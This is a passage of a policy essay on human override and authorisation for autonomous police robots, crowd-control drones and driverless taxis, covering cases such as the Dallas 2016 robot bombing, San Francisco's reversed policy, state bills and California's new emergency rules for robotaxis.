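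The premises also support a stronger rule than the conclusion states. If harm can be permanent, a chance to stop the machine after it starts comes too late, so a person should approve the force beforehand. Brehm takes roughly this position. She argues that people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities, a category that includes most protest policing. A supervisor who only has a veto, and may be looking elsewhere, would not meet this requirement.

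The UN's General Comment 37 prohibits police from using fully autonomous weapons at assemblies if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Nets and pepper spray are normally meant to be less than lethal, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a robot that uses them. A 2016 joint report by two UN Special Rapporteurs, which Brehm cites, called more broadly for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Neither text defines a response time or a maximum number of machines per supervisor, though an override can fail if the response is too slow or the supervisor has too many machines to watch.

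### When the override comes too late

The Gaza drones dropped their canisters from about 30 to 60 feet, according to DroneDJ. Ignoring air resistance, a canister falls that far in 1.4 to 1.9 seconds and lands at 13 to 19 metres a second, fast enough to injure someone before the gas has any effect. On the illustrative figures used earlier for a drone's stopping distance, a supervisor needs 2.3 seconds to notice a danger, decide and get a signal through. If the supervisor first sees the child as the canister leaves the drone, the canister lands before the stop signal arrives. A faster signal would not help, because the drone cannot take back a canister it has released. A stop is still worth having because it can prevent the next release.

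The natural reply is to require prior authorisation, so that a person makes the judgement before the gas is released, when it can still help. But the crowd can move between approval and release. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, so a supervisor should authorise the drop at the moment of release, not while the drone is still on its way. The supervisor should have a live view of where the gas will land, and the authorisation should expire after a few seconds if the drone has not acted on it.

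Designers also have to decide whether an override can only stop or reduce force, or can also order it. A program might block a release of gas because it detects children below. If "human override" means that the supervisor's decision always prevails, the supervisor can order the release anyway. The argument from the UN texts supports only a right to stop or reduce force, so the program's block should stand unless the law gives a separate ground for using force.

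### One supervisor and many machines

The Chinese military says that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones, as Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reported. This was a military test and had nothing to do with protests, but the same technology would interest a police force short of staff. What "control" means at this scale depends on how often the machines need a decision. If each machine makes one request every *T* seconds and the supervisor takes *s* seconds to check a request, one person can keep up with at most

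N = T / s

machines. Say that each drone proposes to use force once every ten minutes, and that a proper look at the picture takes 15 seconds. The limit is then 600 / 15, or 40 drones. With 200 drones, 20 requests arrive every minute and the supervisor can check four of them. Under a veto, the other 16 go ahead with nobody having looked. Under authorisation they wait.

Even 40 is optimistic, because requests bunch together. Whatever makes one machine propose force, such as a sudden surge in the crowd, will set off its neighbours too. If ten drones make a request at once and each allows ten seconds for a veto, all ten act before the supervisor has finished the first check. The recognition system in the earlier example would produce about 327 flags, which would take one person some 82 minutes to review. Under this pressure people stop checking and accept what the machine proposes, a tendency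 known as automation bias, so the documented veto hardly exists in practice.

Authorisation and smaller deployments both address this problem, and they may take less officer time than police fear. The Chinese study reported in the South China Morning Post found that a typical patrol robot could check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an officer's workload. If each review took 15 seconds, a person could review 200 checks in 50 minutes, so one officer could cover about nine such robots in an eight-hour shift. Human approval would therefore remove only a small part of the saving on an ordinary patrol. At a riot, it would slow the response when commanders most wanted speed. Supporters of an override have to accept that delay, because a machine should not use force if no one has time to judge whether it is justified. Police who need faster decisions can assign more people to make them.

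A mandatory rule would need to limit how many machines each person supervises, as well as require an override button. The limit should be based on a test in which many requests arrive at once, because an average over a quiet period would not show whether a supervisor could keep up.

### A supervisor who has orders

Authorisation does not help if the person giving it is willing to approve unlawful force or afraid to refuse. The UN's *Report of the detailed findings of the independent international Commission of inquiry* on the 2018 Gaza protests found reasonable grounds to believe that Israeli forces killed and gravely injured civilians who were not taking part directly in hostilities. The National's *UN rights panel says Israel's Gaza killings might constitute war crimes* gives the toll as 189 Palestinians killed and more than 6,100 wounded. Israel rejected the findings. If the commission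 was right, soldiers used their weapons unlawfully while in full control of them, and a kill switch would not have added to that control.

The Basic Principles say that governments should not punish officers for refusing to carry out an unlawful order to use force. That protection matters more as machines replace officers. TechRadar lists the fact that robots "won't refuse an order" among their attractions. Any of a hundred officers might refuse to attack a peaceful crowd, or might hang back, but if a hundred robots replace them under one supervisor, only the supervisor can refuse, and the commander can choose who that is. A mandatory override preserves the supervisor's ability to refuse, but it does not make up for the loss of the other people who could have refused.

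An officer in a control room, however, has no reason to fire out of fear for his own life, and some security experts told the South China Morning Post that unmanned methods might help the authorities avoid bloodshed. EFF expects the opposite. It argues that an officer on the scene usually has better information and more opportunities to calm things down, and that a remote officer may feel less empathy for the person on the screen. Both effects are plausible, but fear probably matters most when the crowd is armed. Most protests are unarmed, so EFF's worry seems more relevant to ordinary demonstrations.

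Someone outside the control room has to check the supervisor's decisions. The system can record each request, the picture the supervisor saw, the answer and how long it took, so that an independent body can examine the record afterwards. EFF expects companies to claim trade secrecy when a machine has killed someone, so investigators would need access without the manufacturer's consent. A record does not save the person in front of the machine, but supervisors may be more careful if they know someone will read it. Investigators can also use it to see when the veto has become a formality, for example when a supervisor has approved 300 requests in two seconds each, which is too little time to consider them.

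### Who may press the button

ISO's emergency stop is meant for anyone who sees a danger. This is uncontroversial in a factory, because everyone within reach has an interest in the machine working properly. At a protest, some of the people within reach want the machine gone and might press the stop for that reason.

Suppose a robot like Fuxi has pushed a woman against a wall with its shield. If it has a stop button on its body, she or the person beside her can press it. If only the police can stop it, she depends on an operator whose camera may be pointed above her head. The operator has to notice that she is trapped and not just shouting, which may take much longer than the one second assumed in the earlier calculation. The noise of a demonstration makes it hard to call for help, and there may be no officer nearby.

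The objection to a public button is that people will abuse it. Protesters could walk up to each robot and switch it off. Crowds have attacked driverless taxis at protests, so there is little reason to expect them to show restraint towards a police robot with a baton. If a robot is standing between two hostile groups, anyone who disables it also exposes other people to violence.

Still, if the robot fails to stop, the woman at the wall could die, whereas a needless stop usually deprives the police of one robot for only a few minutes. For a slow ground robot that can push or trap people, this difference favours a stop button that anyone can press. The case for the button is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, such as on a staircase.

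Much of the conflict comes from treating the stop as a single function. A public button could do less than a police one. It could halt the robot, disable its weapons and ease the pressure of its arms, but leave the power on so that the robot does not collapse onto the person who pressed the button. It would also alert the operator, who could move the robot again only after checking a live picture of the people around it. Passenger alarms on many modern trains work in a similar way, alerting the driver, who can delay braking until the train is out of a tunnel. The robot should stop at once, however, because it may be crushing someone.

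Such a control would not meet ISO's rules for an emergency stop, because the power stays on and the operator can release the robot from a distance. The robot would also need a full-stop control, which a nearby officer could hold. Bystanders could also appeal to an officer within sight, who could deal with people who press the button for fun. Keeping an officer there would reduce the staff savings that made the robot attractive to the department.

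A stop button doesn't protect people who can't reach it, such as a person with both arms pinned or the 16-month-old in Palo Alto. A robot that works among the public also needs sensors that automatically make it stop and back away when it presses on something.

Drones are different because nobody on the ground can reach them. A radio stop open to the public would let anyone in the crowd bring down an aircraft over everyone else, so control has to stay with the police. That leaves the people underneath with no override except kites like those the Haryana farmers used, which could bring a drone down on the crowd they were meant to protect. The safeguards that matter for these people apply before the gas is released: a person with a clear view of the ground who approves each drop, few enough drones for that person to keep up with, and a rule against flying loaded drones over people whom the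 police have no lawful reason to gas.

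## Armed police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

Requiring a person to approve each use of force would prevent many of the failures that crowd-control drones make possible. It would not have prevented the best-known killing by a police robot, in Dallas in July 2016, because people made every decision in that case.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, as a march against police shootings was ending in central Dallas, an Army Reserve veteran named Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers. He then took cover in a college building, where officers cornered him and tried to talk him into surrendering. According to David Brown, the city's police chief, Johnson told negotiators that he had planted bombs and wanted to kill more officers.

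When the talks broke down, Brown asked his tactical officers for a plan that would keep them out of Johnson's line of fire. They attached about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. Brown approved the plan. Officers steered the robot close to Johnson by remote control, then detonated the charge and killed him. Brown said afterwards that the team had improvised the plan in about 15 or 20 minutes.

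People had to authorise every stage, because the robot could not choose a target or set off the charge itself. Brown could have rejected the plan, the driver could have halted the robot, and whoever held the detonator could have waited. They did not need an override button to stop the robot before the detonation, because it would have done nothing without their next command, and no control could have helped afterwards.

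The argument afterwards was therefore about whether the killing was justified. Brown said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may use deadly force on a suspect who poses a threat of serious physical harm to them or to others. A Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018. But it is unclear whether Johnson was still an immediate danger once officers had surrounded him, since he held no hostages. The use of a robot adds to that doubt, because officers who can send in a machine can often stay behind cover and wait. The same question would have arisen, however, if a police marksman had shot Johnson from a safe position.

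A robot can also end a standoff without hurting anyone. Isaacs and colleagues note that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one in the same year to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Both robots kept officers out of danger, and people decided what each robot would do on arrival.

### San Francisco's policy and its reversal

San Francisco took up the question because a California transparency law that took effect in 2022 requires police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for its use. The San Francisco police had a dozen working ground robots, bought between 2010 and 2017 to assess bombs and see into places with poor visibility. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*.

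The San Francisco Police Department wanted the option of sending a robot with an explosive charge to "contact, incapacitate, or disorient" a violent or armed suspect when lives were at stake. It said it had no plans to put guns on its robots. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted eight to three to allow the use of robots with explosive charges in these cases.

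The supervisors had first amended the policy so that officers could use a robot this way only after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation, or after concluding that these would not subdue the suspect. The amended policy also allowed only a limited number of high-ranking officers to authorise it.

The first condition is weaker than it sounds, because officers could skip alternatives they judged would fail. The second leaves the decision to a senior officer, who may be at headquarters and relying on others' reports. The Dallas police would have met both conditions, since they negotiated first and their chief approved the plan. In effect, San Francisco's policy would have given its officers a standing option to do what Dallas officers improvised in minutes.

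The conditions that the Los Angeles Times reported all apply to the decision to use the robot. None covers stopping it after it has set off, when the suspect may drop his gun or a hostage may run into the room. Somebody then needs the authority to call off the attack, but the officer with the best view may be too junior to have it.

Halting the robot would not be enough, because it would leave a live charge on the floor, possibly beside an armed man. A rule for stopping a robot carrying explosives would have to cover the charge separately from the motors. It would have to specify who can cancel the detonation and how police should recover the explosives, and require that a lost radio link cannot trigger the charge.

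The public debate in San Francisco was about whether police should be allowed to kill with robots at all. The city's public defender's office objected to "the ability to kill community members remotely" and asked the board to restore wording that barred police from using robots for force against anyone. Shamann Walton, the board's president, voted no, arguing that more weapons meant more chances for harmful encounters between police and people of colour. Rafael Mandelman, who voted yes, was troubled by rhetoric that portrayed the police as untrustworthy and dangerous.

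On 6 December, after a week of protest, the board reversed itself and barred police from using robots for deadly force. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who changed sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The board also sent the matter back to a committee, so a later vote could reopen it. Oakland's police had already dropped a similar proposal after a public backlash.

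The reversal dealt with deadly force by robots and left their use of less-lethal weapons unsettled. San Francisco's police also began flying drones regularly about two years ago, and Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that this use has outpaced the department's written policy and evaded local and state oversight. Their complaint concerns surveillance, but written rules on stopping or authorising robots could also fall behind what officers do.

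### Bans, and what they let police keep

In *Force*, the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium that would bar police from arming a robot for use against a person, using one in a way reasonably likely to injure or kill, or physically threatening anyone with one. The moratorium would also cover less-lethal weapons, and the centre's *Police Robots* says that "robots" includes drones. A separate rule would forbid robots from deliberately touching people or blocking their way without consent, with narrow exceptions for rescues and hazards.

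The centre's first reason is that robotic force is too risky while American police lack effective oversight and are legally protected from liability. Its second is that more research is needed on how armed robots affect people. A better stop button would not address either concern. The moratorium could last until a task force had worked out what safeguards armed robots would need, and those safeguards would be the natural place to require an override.

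The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) goes almost as far. Anyone who knowingly made, sold or operated an armed robot or drone would face at least 18 months in custody. Police could still use one to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A third exemption covers testing and training, but it refers to itself and omits bomb disposal, apparently because of a drafting error.

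The Massachusetts bill's police exemption allows the destruction of property, so police could not legally use an explosive charge to kill someone, as they did in Dallas. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes the exemption more broadly, as covering "emergency situations involving imminent threats", which sounds as if it would allow such a killing. Even under the bill's narrower wording, police could legally use a charge to breach a wall, and the blast might kill a person behind it. Whether that use was legal would then depend largely on what the officers said they were trying to destroy.

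The bill also prohibits using a robot to physically restrain a person, and the police exemptions do not mention restraint. It would therefore probably be illegal for Massachusetts police to use a robot dog that fires nets, like the one Nexwise sells in China, even if an officer approved every shot.

The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. It was still before the Senate's Ways and Means Committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The formal session was due to end on 31 July, so the bill has probably missed its best chance of passing this year.

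Robot makers support the Massachusetts approach. Boston Dynamics' representatives testified for the Senate version in July 2025, and in 2022 the company and five others pledged not to weaponise their robots. The main American trade association for drones praised the "proper carveouts" for the military and police in a release from the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil-liberties group. This support makes commercial sense, because a ban on flamethrowers mounted on robot dogs protects the reputation of unarmed ones, and the exemptions leave police departments as customers.

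New York has two competing state bills. Senator Jeremy Cooney's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), has police exemptions much like those in Massachusetts but relies on civil penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. As of April 2026, it had been in committee since January (BillTrack50, *NY S03133*, 2025).

Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar sponsor the other bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), which has no exemptions. It would bar police from using an armed robot, using any robot in a way that "can potentially cause injury", or observing civilians with any robot. Read literally, it would stop police from using a drone to search for a lost child, and it might stop them from using a robot for routine bomb disposal. Legislators have introduced versions of the bill since 2021. The Assembly's copy was still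 in committee in June 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7180* (2025).

In New York City, Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill on 30 April 2026 to bar the police from using armed robots, or using robots in ways likely to injure people, according to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026). Police policy already forbids arming robots, so the bill would mainly make it harder for a future commissioner to allow it. The bill excludes drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. This is a large gap, because most of the new armed products are drones.

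In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a ban on armed robots that had no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force, Police Magazine reported. A successor bill was referred to the state Senate's public safety committee in March 2025, the last step listed in CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025).

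The Massachusetts bill and the two New York State bills limit what a robot may carry and what police may use it for, but none requires that anyone be able to stop it. The Massachusetts bill would also require police to report the time, target and purpose of every use of an armed robot, but not whether anyone tried to stop it. The state's public safety secretary, who would write the detailed rules, could add both missing requirements without a new law.

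### Armed drones for police and schools

Since 2018, federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A weapon counts as dangerous if it can readily cause death or serious injury, so it is debatable whether irritants and stun devices qualify. North Dakota's legislature made a similar distinction in 2015, when it banned lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

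Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia wants the FAA to run a pilot programme for police drones with non-lethal devices. He wants them for active shootings and hostage-takings, and argues that they would protect officers without requiring deadly force. PolicySoup's *S. 4309 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill for the programme as introduced on 15 April 2026 and sent to the Senate's commerce committee.

Some companies are going ahead without such a programme. Campus Guardian Angel planned to start pilots in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, with drones that swarm around a gunman, crash into him and shoot irritants at him. EFF objects that demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone may hit the children fleeing behind it. The demonstrations also don't show who can call a drone off. If a drone dived at a pupil who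 had picked up the gunman's weapon, a teacher would need a way to stop it within a second or two.

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-armed drone in 2022 and paused the project after a backlash. According to Isaacs and colleagues, the company has made clear that it is still considering the idea. It also acquired a firm that markets a "sound distraction system", a drone attachment that can emit five bursts of 165 decibels. A handgun produces about 140 decibels, so each burst has roughly 18 times the sound pressure of a gunshot. The Massachusetts bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten or to cause death, incapacitation or physical injury, so a vendor could claim that the attachment is not a weapon because it is designed only to distract.

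Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police, has changed its public position on weapons. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast in June 2026 that the company had earlier led people to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He now considers it misguided for a technology company to write such bans. He was asked about the military, and nothing he said shows that Skydio plans an armed drone for police. But EFF points out that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on legislation, and Bry's remarks show how easily a company can drop such a commitment.

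Guariglia (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, that lawmakers had "precious little time" to act. EFF wants cities and states not to buy armed drones or robots. It also wants any rule to cover both and to forbid every kind of bodily harm, including from pepper spray, rubber bullets and deliberate collisions. San Francisco's ban on deadly force would not meet this standard.

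### A ban or an override

Supporters of armed robots usually have in mind a rare emergency in which a gunman is killing people behind a locked door and the first officers through it may die. A robot can go in first while an officer behind cover watches the video and decides whether to use force. The officer is in less danger, so he can wait a few more seconds to see whether the gunman surrenders. If the robot carries tear gas instead of explosives, the gunman may survive as well. On this view, a dependable override makes the robot safer than an officer with a rifle.

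Critics reply that the same safety makes force easier to choose. The Policing Project reports a fear that armed robots could increase the use of force overall, much like EFF's fear about remote officers. Weapons could also misfire, and outsiders could hack the controls. An override may even help the robots spread, because officials can truthfully promise that a human will always be in charge, as one was in Dallas. San Francisco's supervisors approved deadly robots just after adding safeguards to the policy.

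Whether an armed robot saves lives depends on what police would do without it. Suppose, for illustration, that chiefs approve an explosive robot in 100 standoffs. In 90 of them, officers would otherwise have stormed the building and killed the suspect, losing one officer in every ten raids. In the other ten, the suspect would have surrendered if police had waited. The robots save nine officers and kill ten people who would have surrendered, so a chief who is right nine times out of ten could still cause more deaths than he prevents. An override would not prevent the ten mistakes, because the person who could use it believes that the force is necessary.

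When the Policing Project drew up its framework, American police had not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas in 2016, though few laws prohibited it. That counts against the prediction that one use would quickly lead to many, but it also suggests that police rarely need the option, so a ban would hinder them little. One killing is too little evidence to show whether armed robots make officers more willing to use force.

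The case for a ban therefore looks stronger for lethal weapons. The situations that might justify an explosive robot are very rare, and the main risk is that a person deliberately decides to use one, which an override doesn't prevent. Less-lethal weapons are a harder case. An officer who would otherwise carry tear gas to a barricaded man's window is safer if a robot carries it, and the man may be too, as long as the police use the robot only where they would have sent the officer. A legislature that allows this should require the same approval for each release as for gas dropped from a drone, and should let an officer at the scene cancel the release without asking a superior.

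A robot carrying only a camera can knock someone down or pin them against a door. Police in a state that banned armed robots would therefore still need a reliable way to stop unarmed ones.

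## Driverless taxis at emergency scenes

Driverless taxis are unarmed and privately owned, but they are the autonomous machines that firefighters and police are most likely to find in their way. During a power cut in December 2025, 829 cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove through one part of San Francisco within eleven hours. No police force described so far has nearly as many robots. Each car weighs about two tonnes, and its software controls when it goes, waits or pulls over. Since July 2026, California has required the companies to give emergency officials ways to stop and move these cars. Its requirements are far more detailed than those in any of the American bills on police robots.

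### Hoses, a pedestrian and a crowd

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded about 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. In January, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove up to the hoses at a fire. The city told state regulators that firefighters could not keep the car off the hoses until they smashed its front window. Other cars stopped in front of fire engines and stayed there, and a stop button would not have helped because those cars needed to move.

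The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a car's minimal risk condition only by the risk of a crash, so a car that blocks a fire engine, for example by stopping across the doors of a fire station, could still meet the definition. The companion rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require each company to explain how a failing car will move out of the traffic lanes where practicable.

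A driverless car can do more harm by moving out of the traffic lane than by stopping in it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

At that speed, a car travels 20 feet in about two seconds. A remote supervisor would have had a few seconds at most to understand that a person was under the car and get a stop signal to it, which is barely possible on the stopping-distance figures used earlier. The car had already stopped itself, as an emergency stop would have done, but then it started moving again. Under ISO's rules for factory machines, it would have stayed still until a person reset it.

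The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise disputed this claim. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people in the crowd vandalised and burned at least five Waymo cars, and the company withdrew its service from the area. A robotaxi stops for anyone standing in front of it, so a few people can trap one. Neither the company nor the police can then get it out without pushing through the crowd. An override instructing the whole fleet to stay away, sent before the first car arrived, would have helped.

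### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. The assistant can advise the car or give it a new goal but does not steer it. The car waits at the junction until someone answers, so the answer serves as authorisation to cross.

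In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals had failed by noon and that its cars handled the outages for the first few hours. It said requests to its assistants rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the assistants fell behind. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended rides about nine minutes later.

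Suspending rides did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. An empty car still has to reach a depot or find somewhere to park, and may come to more dark traffic signals on the way.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. The company says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' mistakes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars got through most of the signals without a long wait. But one stationary car can hold up everyone behind it, so a low failure rate was enough to cause serious disruption.

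Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, and declined to speculate about the crews' wider experience. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials described at least three Waymo cars that had directly hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, these cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had started the power cut. Both counts could be accurate, because a car can delay an ambulance even if no one moves it by hand.

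Waymo and the city agree that the surge in requests slowed the assistants' answers. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge had also slowed the hotline for emergency crews. The hotline was the city's means of overruling a car, and it failed at the same time and for the same reason as the cars' ordinary supervision. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, the city's emergency management director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

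Lost connections may also have contributed. The power cut knocked out mobile networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections. The backlog was probably the larger cause, since nearly all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since traffic signals had been dark for about five hours before the surge and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend rides.

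Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free certain cars before the others can move. Assistants who handle each car as a separate request may miss this and could approve a crossing for a car that has nowhere to go.

### How a fleet overwhelms its supervisors

A queueing calculation shows how supervisors who keep up easily on a normal day can fail badly in a citywide emergency. The figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 15 supervisors are on duty, each taking 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can answer 30 requests a minute.

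On a normal day each car requests help once every 40 minutes, so the centre receives 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary in the usual way, about one request in ten has to wait, and the average wait is under a second. A manager might conclude from these figures that the centre has too many staff.

Then the power fails, and each car sends a request every ten minutes. The fleet now makes 80 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 50 cars a minute. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving produce only as many requests as the assistants can answer. Under the formula used earlier for drones, one person can keep up with T / s machines, where T is the time between requests and s is the handling time. That is 20 cars for each assistant, or 300 for all fifteen, which leaves the other 500 stopped in the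 road.

When requests exceed capacity, the average time a car spends waiting for its answer is

W = Ns / c − T

where N is the number of cars and c the number of assistants. Here it is 800 × 0.5 / 15 − 10, or about 17 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| | Time between requests | Handling time | Assistants | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
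| Normal day | 40 min | 30 s | 15 | about 10 | under 1 s before an assistant is free |
| Power cut | 10 min | 30 s | 15 | 500 | 17 min |
| Power cut, harder questions | 10 min | 60 s | 15 | 650 | 43 min |
| Power cut, double the staff | 10 min | 30 s | 30 | 200 | 3 min |
| Power cut, half as many questions | 20 min | 30 s | 15 | 200 | 7 min |

Doubling the staff still leaves 200 cars in the road. Ten minutes after the surge begins, more than 300 cars are already waiting, so the company would need at least 40 assistants within a few minutes to keep up. Calling people in from home would take too long. The company can cut requests faster by parking cars early or letting them cross without contacting an assistant.

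Waymo's filing describes an internal alert that goes off when its cars' confirmation requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, after which the cars there send fewer confirmation requests. The company describes the old confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment, which it is now adapting to a larger fleet.

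Waymo therefore responded to overloaded human oversight partly by reducing it. This is reasonable at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because the car has a traffic rule to follow and a needless wait can hold up an ambulance. It would be hard to justify for a machine that might use force, because an unnecessary wait is usually safer than a mistaken use of force. The blackout marker also solves only the problem that occurred in December. After an earthquake, the cars might need help with rubble or a cracked bridge, and Waymo would again need enough people to respond or would have to park the fleet.

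The hotline is much easier to fix. If each of the dispatchers' 31 calls had taken ten minutes, the total would have been about five hours of work, so a handful of dedicated staff could probably have handled them that evening. The emergency line needs its own staff, just as a robot's stop circuit should be separate from the computer that steers it.

### California's rules for emergency crews

California's legislature passed the law behind the new rules, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. It came into operation on 1 July 2026, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The DMV's detailed regulations followed on 28 April 2026, with the emergency provisions also starting on 1 July. A company that runs driverless cars weighing less than 10,001 pounds must certify that it meets these requirements:

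- Hotline: whenever its cars are on public roads, someone who knows the car's situation answers emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.
- Voice link: an official standing near a car can use a device to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds.
- Remote help: the company's staff can immobilise the car, allow an official to move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Manual override: if the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company trains them to do so.
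- Emergency geofencing: an official can send the company a message identifying an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold was more than a hundred times the new limit. But the limit applies only to answering the call and sets no deadline for moving the car. A company could answer every call in 20 seconds and still leave a car in front of a fire engine while its staff worked out what to do.

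The duty to provide a manual override applies only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system". A converted ordinary car has a steering wheel and pedals that a firefighter can use once the software disengages. A robotaxi built without them may have no override system, and this provision does not require the company to add one. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists access to manual overrides among the requirements without mentioning the condition.

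If there is no manual override, the crew depends on the company's remote staff. The rule joins the three abilities it lists for these staff with "or", so on a strict reading a company might comply even if its staff could only immobilise the car, which would not help an ambulance crew stuck behind it. A regulator would probably expect all three, but changing "or" to "and" would remove the doubt.

Under the statute, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or approve an expansion, unless the company certifies its own compliance with the hotline, voice-link and override duties. The provisions do not require a test under load. A hotline that answers in 30 seconds on a quiet day may be slower when the whole fleet needs help at once.

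Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's technology blog, think a court could strike down requirements such as the voice device because they may intrude on vehicle design, which federal regulators oversee. The lawyers also report that leading state and federal politicians have promised to undo the rules.

### Telling a fleet to leave, and the fleet having left

The DMV's rule gives a company two minutes after a geofencing message arrives to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area. Assembly Bill 1777 also applies the deadline to issuing the instruction. A company that sends the instruction 90 seconds after the message arrives has met the deadline, even if twenty of its cars are still inside the area half an hour later.

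The DMV's announcement sounds stricter than the regulation. It says that any car already inside the zone "must exit", that no more may enter, and that breaches may lead to a permit being restricted or suspended. But the DMV had deliberately matched the regulation to the statute's weaker wording. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV accepted commenters' objection that its draft definition of an avoidance area went further than the statute allowed. If a company's cars lingered in a zone, the company would have a good argument that it had complied.

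A fire crew may have to wait several minutes for a driverless taxi to leave the zone. A car one kilometre inside it, moving at 15 kilometres an hour in heavy traffic, needs four minutes to get out after it receives the instruction. In a power cut, the car may also have to stop at a dark traffic signal and send a request for permission to cross, which then waits behind requests from other cars. To get its cars out quickly, a company has to let the order to leave replace these requests or give them priority.

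A rule requiring companies to empty the zone within two minutes would be worse, because no company can guarantee that in blocked traffic, and a car trying to meet the deadline might push past pedestrians or drive through the emergency scene. The state could instead require each company to report how long its last car took to leave, and then investigate the slow cases.

Officials also have to arrange the channel for geofencing messages in advance. After an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary details. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may all send a message, and they can identify the place with just a street address or junction. The message must state how long the restriction will initially last, and officials can extend it.

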